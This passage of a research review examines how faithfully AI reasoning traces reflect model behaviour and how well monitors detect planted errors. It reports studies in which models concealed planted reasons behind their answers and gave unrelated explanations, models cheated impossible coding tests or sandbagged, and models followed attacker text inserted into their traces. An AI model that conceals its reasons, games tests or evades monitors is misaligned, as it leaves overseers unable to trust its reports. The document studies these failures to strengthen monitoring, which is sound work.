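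The researchers then planted in the model's thinking a reason to leave the item out, and let the model continue. Extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, while plausible hints gave a milder one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. Each of three models produced 100 responses per request in each condition. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and another language model judged whether the reply presented the planted reason as the responding model's own.

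| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Extreme hint disclosed | Plausible hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the answers. Averaged over the three models, the replies did not disclose extreme hints 92% of the time and plausible ones 60% of the time. Instead, they gave unrelated explanations, such as a preference for a diversity of fields.

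The figures for plausible hints may overstate how often models concealed the reason, because the follow-up question seems to have been asked in every run with a hint, even when the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56.4% of the runs with plausible hints. If all its disclosures came from those runs, it disclosed the reason in 63% of them. The same correction for extreme hints gives only 7%, so the main finding stands. Another objection is that the model didn't write the reason itself, so a reply that disowned the planted text could be honest and still not count as disclosure.

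In all of these runs, the planted reason was in the trace, where a monitor could have read it, but the model's later explanation was unreliable. OpenAI found something similar when researchers asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Giving the monitor the reasoning a model wrote before replying helped more than giving it the reply alone. So a monitor can usefully question a model, but it should read the new trace as well as the answer.

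### Agents that use tools

An agent also reasons from search results, files and other tool output, any of which can introduce a fault. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes replacing one tool result in runs that had succeeded, then letting the agent continue with working tools. The questions required facts from several documents. Across 3,175 altered runs, 87.5% of those judged still ended in the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Recovery ranged from 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B to 94–98% for GPT-4.1. The agents often noticed missing or irrelevant results, but usually missed false ones that read well.

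The researchers chose tool results that mattered to the original run, so the high recovery rate can't mean that the agents didn't need them. The agents could look things up again. A monitor that flags bad evidence only when an agent mentions it will miss many cases, including some in which the agent acts on the evidence.

Influences from tools may also be harder to see in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, 2026) placed signs of a user's preferences either in the user's message or in a tool result. Every model more often adopted the preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool. Testing a monitor only on hints in the user's message would therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

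*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an edit to an agent's reasoning that seemed to have no effect. The agent was handling log files that were either locked or unlocked. The researchers changed the trace to say that alpha.log was unlocked, but the agent still concluded that it shouldn't touch the file and acted on another one. It may have been following the same conclusion, which remained in the edited trace. Across similar cases, edits made the command to move the file more probable but changed few complete commands. An experimenter who recorded only the commands would have missed most of this effect.

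### Measuring monitorability directly

OpenAI's researchers test whether a monitor can predict what a model does. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, they change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, they use problems with only a few valid solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace.
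- In an outcome test, they use behaviour that they can identify independently. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, for instance, it must have cheated.

The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and labeling every run as cheating scores 0.

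The intervention test resembles fault injection, but it changes the input and lets the model write its own trace in response. This suits monitoring better because the monitor reads the kind of text it will see in use. However, the test doesn't show which steps determine the answer.

Across 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that monitors given reasoning traces did much better in almost every setting than monitors given only actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, though OpenAI warns that larger ones might.

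In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI already used trace monitoring to detect misbehaviour in its internal agents. They promised to publish monitorability results alongside future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remained an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this limitation as reassuring, presumably because a model that can't control its trace will find it harder to hide a plan there. It describes monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

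### Using fault injection to support a monitor

The results of these tests can vary widely between tasks, so it makes sense to run them on the tasks the monitor will cover. In Li and colleagues' study, the timing agreement for Llama 3.1 8B was 91% on one set of logic problems and 28% on the planning problems. A result from school arithmetic is therefore a poor predictor of the result when a model handles email or edits code.

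The tests also need to be repeated after each round of training, even if the overall score seems stable. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the trained version, the share of mismatches that were confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share that were confident contradictions between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to catch confabulated steps could miss these contradictions.

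An apparent change may also be noise. In OpenAI's tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability seemed to fall late in one training run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to how they had selected questions. They had kept every question on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention than without it, but chance alone produces that result on about half the questions where the intervention has no effect. They now use 60% of the runs to select questions and the rest to calculate the score. Too few questions then qualified late in training to give a reliable score. Retesting promising steps with fresh runs guards against the same selection error.

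If injecting a fault into a step does not change the answer, that does not prove the step had no effect on the answer. A monitor should still read the step, because it might reveal an intention.

Developers also shouldn't simply train models to score higher on these tests. Somov and colleagues found that training models to follow edited structures made their decisions depend more on those structures, which is useful when a doctor corrects a checklist and expects the decision to change. But a model that follows whatever its trace contains will also follow text from an attacker, as the Qwen models did in nearly all the runs with extreme hints. A developer would want the model to follow legitimate corrections and reject malicious ones, and a single rate of changed answers can't distinguish the two.

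### From small open models to frontier agents

Most of the step-level results come from models much smaller than the ones companies now deploy as agents. Jia and Mu tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Hao and colleagues included two much larger open models but left out closed models because their developers don't publish the reasoning traces. Outsiders can't inject faults into a trace they can't see or edit, so the companies would have to run many of these tests themselves.

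The tests show that a trace can contain idle steps, leave out an influence on the answer, or absorb planted text. These effects can probably occur in other models and tasks too, since nothing about them is specific to arithmetic. Their rates may not carry over. A problem at the limit of a 9-billion-parameter model may be trivial for a frontier model, which would then have little need for the written steps. But the same frontier model may depend heavily on its trace in a long task that the small model couldn't attempt.

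Size may also affect how easy a model is to monitor, even when capability is equal. OpenAI trained models using amounts of computing power that spanned a hundredfold range. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often nearly match a larger one while being easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once and measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off could differ for other kinds of work.

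After a fault, an agent can recover in ways that a model writing out arithmetic can't, such as reopening a file or repeating a search. A test on a frontier agent would therefore have to alter the reasoning and the tool results separately, and record the agent's intermediate actions as well as its final answer. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then restores it, a test of the final answer alone would count this as a recovery, even though a monitor needed to stop the deletion.

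## Can planted errors measure how well a monitor reads?

An error such as "12 x 3 = 46" can also test the monitor that reads a trace. The experimenter plants known errors in a set of traces, gives the traces to the monitor, and counts how many errors it finds. The model that wrote the traces doesn't have to continue them, so the result measures only the monitor.

### Estimating how many errors are left

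Software engineers have used this method, called fault seeding, since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea and compares it to the way biologists count fish. They release marked fish into a lake and later check how many of the fish they catch are marked. Similarly, an engineer adds known bugs to a program and checks how many of them a tester finds.

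Suppose an experimenter plants 20 errors in a set of traces, and a monitor finds 15 of them along with 6 real errors. If planted and real errors are equally easy to find, the monitor has found three quarters of each. The estimated number of real errors is

20 × 6 / 15 = 8,

so about two are still undiscovered.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The 95% interval for a detection rate of 15 in 20 runs from about 53% to 89%, which gives between 7 and 11 real errors. The range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the 6 real errors found. In an example based on *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a program has 80 original bugs and 20 seeded ones, and a tester finds 25 bugs in total. If five of the 25 are seeded, the estimate is 80, which is correct. If four are seeded, it is 105, and if six are seeded, it is 63.

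Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't remove it. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a lake of chub and trout. Wildlife officers release 1,000 tagged chub, and anglers later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged ones, so the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The officers can't use the same ratio for trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Planted errors correspond to the chub and real errors to the trout. If the monitor above finds 75% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, there are 15 real errors rather than the estimated 8.

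One remedy in the 1977 report is to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each category. But engineers get no estimate for a category in which the tester finds nothing, which is where they need one most.

A monitor can also flag a correct step, so someone has to check that the 6 steps counted as real errors are wrong before using the formula.

### Noticing an error and locating it

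Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, used planted errors to test three language models as judges of reasoning: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini. They took 450 solutions, each 8 to 30 steps long, to competition mathematics problems. People had labelled every step as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution, 30 to 90% of the way through, so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged. They call the rewritten step "acausal", meaning that it is illogical, not that it has no effect on the answer.

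In one test, the judge read the trace up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, it read the whole trace and named the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the original traces to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: error caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole trace: error reported | Whole trace: false alarms | Whole trace: correct step named |
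|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges reported an error in about 90% of the altered traces, but also in 40 to 55% of the traces without errors. If one trace in ten contained an error, only about a fifth of the traces o4-mini flagged would have one.

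In about a quarter of the altered traces, o4-mini reported an error but named the wrong step. Many of these reports are probably false alarms in traces that happened to contain a planted error. That would explain why all three judges tended to name a step before the planted error. Mittal and Arike similarly suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

They also suggest that combining the three judges could catch more than 98% of the errors in the single-step test. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any of the three did would repeat all of DeepSeek's false alarms, so its false alarm rate would be at least 29.6%. The judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better on every measure.

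People also notice errors more often than they can locate them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 volunteers from university classes solutions written by GPT-5. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces and checked each by hand. The traces came in six formats, such as plain step-by-step reasoning or a plan followed by a solution. Participants chose the step they thought was wrong and then the type of error.

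| Format | Altered traces read | Error noticed | Correct step chosen | Type also correct | False alarms on unaltered traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26 | 25 | 15 | 6 | 3 of 24 |
| Step by step | 24 | 22 | 21 | 10 | 2 of 26 |
| Several sampled traces | 46 | 43 | 30 | 14 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 24 | 23 | 12 | 0 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of subproblems | 26 | 24 | 19 | 11 | 5 of 24 |
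| Template from similar problems | 27 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 4 of 23 |
| Total | 173 | 163 | 109 | 43 | 32 of 227 |

Overall, participants noticed 94% of the errors, located 63%, and both located and correctly classified 25%. The 94% includes cases where they answered "I cannot determine" when asked which step contained the error. Some of the classification mistakes may come from overlap between the categories, because a reader could reasonably call a miscopied number either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

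Participants chose the plan format as the most helpful more often than any other, but they located only half of the errors in it. They located 21 of 24 in the step-by-step format, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that the preferred formats produced more false alarms, but the difference between 2 in 26 and 5 in 26 could easily be due to chance.

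The 94% probably overstates how often a person would notice an error in normal use. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors in only some, so they could find an error by comparing the traces, whereas a monitor usually has only one.

### Noticing a missing step

A reader may also need to notice when a trace leaves something out. Mittal and Arike deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, producing 1,800 shortened traces. The judges graded each trace from 0 to 4 for "coverage", which here means how much of the necessary reasoning is present and is unrelated to the engineers' coverage factor. Mittal and Arike again used GPT-4.1 for the reference grades, but this time gave it the original trace and the deleted steps.

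| Middle steps deleted | Reference grade | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

All three judges gave higher grades than the reference at every level. They also ranked the traces poorly by completeness, since the correlation between their grades and the reference grades never exceeded 0.33.

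No person checked the reference grades, so they may be wrong in absolute terms. Comparing GPT-4.1's grades with each other is more informative. With 70% of the middle steps removed, it gave an average grade of 2.95 when it was given only the shortened trace and 2.17 when it was also given a list of the deletions. Part of that drop may come from the list itself, which could prompt any grader to be stricter. Still, the result suggests that a strong model fills in missing steps as it reads and doesn't detect that they are missing.

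### Are planted errors as hard to find as real ones?

In the whole-trace test, the unchanged later steps can reveal the planted error. If "36 - 6 = 30" comes after "12 x 3 = 46", a reader can see the contradiction without multiplying anything. When a model makes the mistake itself, it often uses the wrong number in later steps, so the rest of the trace is consistent with the error.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro plant an error in a correct trace and carry it through to a wrong final answer. They kept an altered trace only if it passed three filters:

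- Its length was within 15% of the original's.
- It contained no phrase that would give the error away, such as "incorrect" or "I made a mistake".
- Its final answer differed from the correct one.

These filters make the traces harder to recognise as altered, but they also affect which errors remain. About 97% of the altered traces for LSAT questions (logic problems from a law school admission test) met the length limit, compared with 68% for MATH and 55% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The filters were probably more likely to remove errors that required more rewriting.

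Three small models then judged whether each trace was fully correct. Roytburg and colleagues also tested the small models on real errors, taken from problems that most of the reasoning models had got wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong traces the monitor flags and the share of correct traces it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Monitor | MATH, planted | MATH, real | LSAT, planted | LSAT, real | GPQA, planted | GPQA, real |
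|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 86.5% | 79.3% | 64.6% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.2% | 70.4% | 65.1% | 81.4% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 50.1% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% |

For the two better monitors, planted errors were easier than real ones on MATH and harder on LSAT. An experimenter therefore can't correct the results by assuming that planted errors are always easier. However, the real errors came from harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

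The gap can be much wider for a single reasoning model. In traces from GPT-OSS-120B, Phi-3-Mini caught 77% of the planted errors on MATH but only 35% of the real ones. If those traces contained 100 real errors, the seeding formula would estimate about 45. On LSAT, the same monitor caught 35% of the planted errors and 91% of the real ones, so the formula would estimate more than 250 real errors if there were 100.

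A monitor's performance also depends on which model wrote the trace. Roytburg and colleagues measured how often a weak model reaches the right answer when it continues from part of a stronger model's trace, which they call transfer utility. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's alarms were right more often for traces from models with high transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for planted errors. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for trace length. They suggest that small monitors lack the scientific knowledge to check GPQA traces, however clear the traces are.

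How many planted errors a monitor catches also depends on the kind of error. In Mittal and Arike's single-step test, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 30 of 37 errors that involved moderate rewording. The errors it missed were in steps with fewer mathematical symbols. A test that only alters numbers would therefore probably overestimate how well a monitor reads an argument in words.

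### Which errors should count?

Finding an error doesn't show that the error affected the answer. Mittal and Arike argue that their altered steps matter to the answer because people had labelled the original steps as advancing the solution, but they didn't test this by having a model continue from the altered step. In Roytburg and colleagues' traces, the answer changes only because Gemini rewrote the answer. When Lim and colleagues asked participants whether the error they had found affected the final answer, the participants said yes in 148 of 153 cases. Lim and colleagues count a yes as the deepest level of verification, but they didn't test whether the error would have changed GPT-5's answer.

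Software testers face a related problem in mutation analysis, which measures how many small changes to a program a set of tests can detect. Some changes, called equivalent mutants, never alter what the program does, so no test can detect them. In an example from *Fault-Based Testing*, a set of tests detects one of four changes, a score of 25%. One of the other three is an equivalent mutant, and excluding it raises the score to 33%. Unlike a test, a monitor can notice an error that has no effect, but such errors can still distort its score.

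To find out which planted errors have an effect, an experimenter can combine the two uses of fault injection:

1. Measure each planted error's effect, *e*, as the increase in the share of wrong answers when the model continues from the altered step instead of the original.
2. Give the monitor the altered traces with the continuations the model wrote, mixed with unaltered ones. Record the share of runs in which it flags the planted error, *d*, and its false alarms.
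3. Weight each detection rate by the effect of the error: Σ *eᵢdᵢ* / Σ *eᵢ*.

Suppose that each of 20 planted errors either always changes the answer or never does, and a monitor finds 15 of them:

| Effect of the error | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't change the answer | 11 | 1 |

The monitor's ordinary score is 75%, but it found only four of the eight errors that changed the answer. A monitor that found 10 of the 20 planted errors, including all eight of those, would be more useful for preventing wrong answers.

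Using the model's own continuations also makes the reading test more realistic. If the model uses the 46, its later steps are consistent with that number, and if it corrects the line, the correction appears in the text the monitor reads. If the monitor has to stop an agent before it acts, the experimenter should show the monitor only the text written before the action.

The weighted score still treats all planted errors as equally common. To estimate what share of the model's own harmful mistakes the monitor would catch, the experimenter also has to multiply each term by *pᵢ*, the rate at which the model makes that mistake:

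Σ *pᵢeᵢdᵢ* / Σ *pᵢeᵢ*.

This still assumes that the monitor finds a planted error as easily as a real one of the same kind, so the experimenter should check detection rates on a sample of real errors.

These weights suit a monitor that looks for wrong answers. Monitoring for misconduct needs a separate test, because a sentence can reveal misconduct without affecting the answer.

On easy tasks, few planted errors will change the answer. Gemma followed only 3.9% of the numerical errors that Jia and Mu planted in school word problems, so an experimenter would need about 2,560 altered runs to get 100 wrong answers. On multistep arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5%, about 155 runs would be enough.
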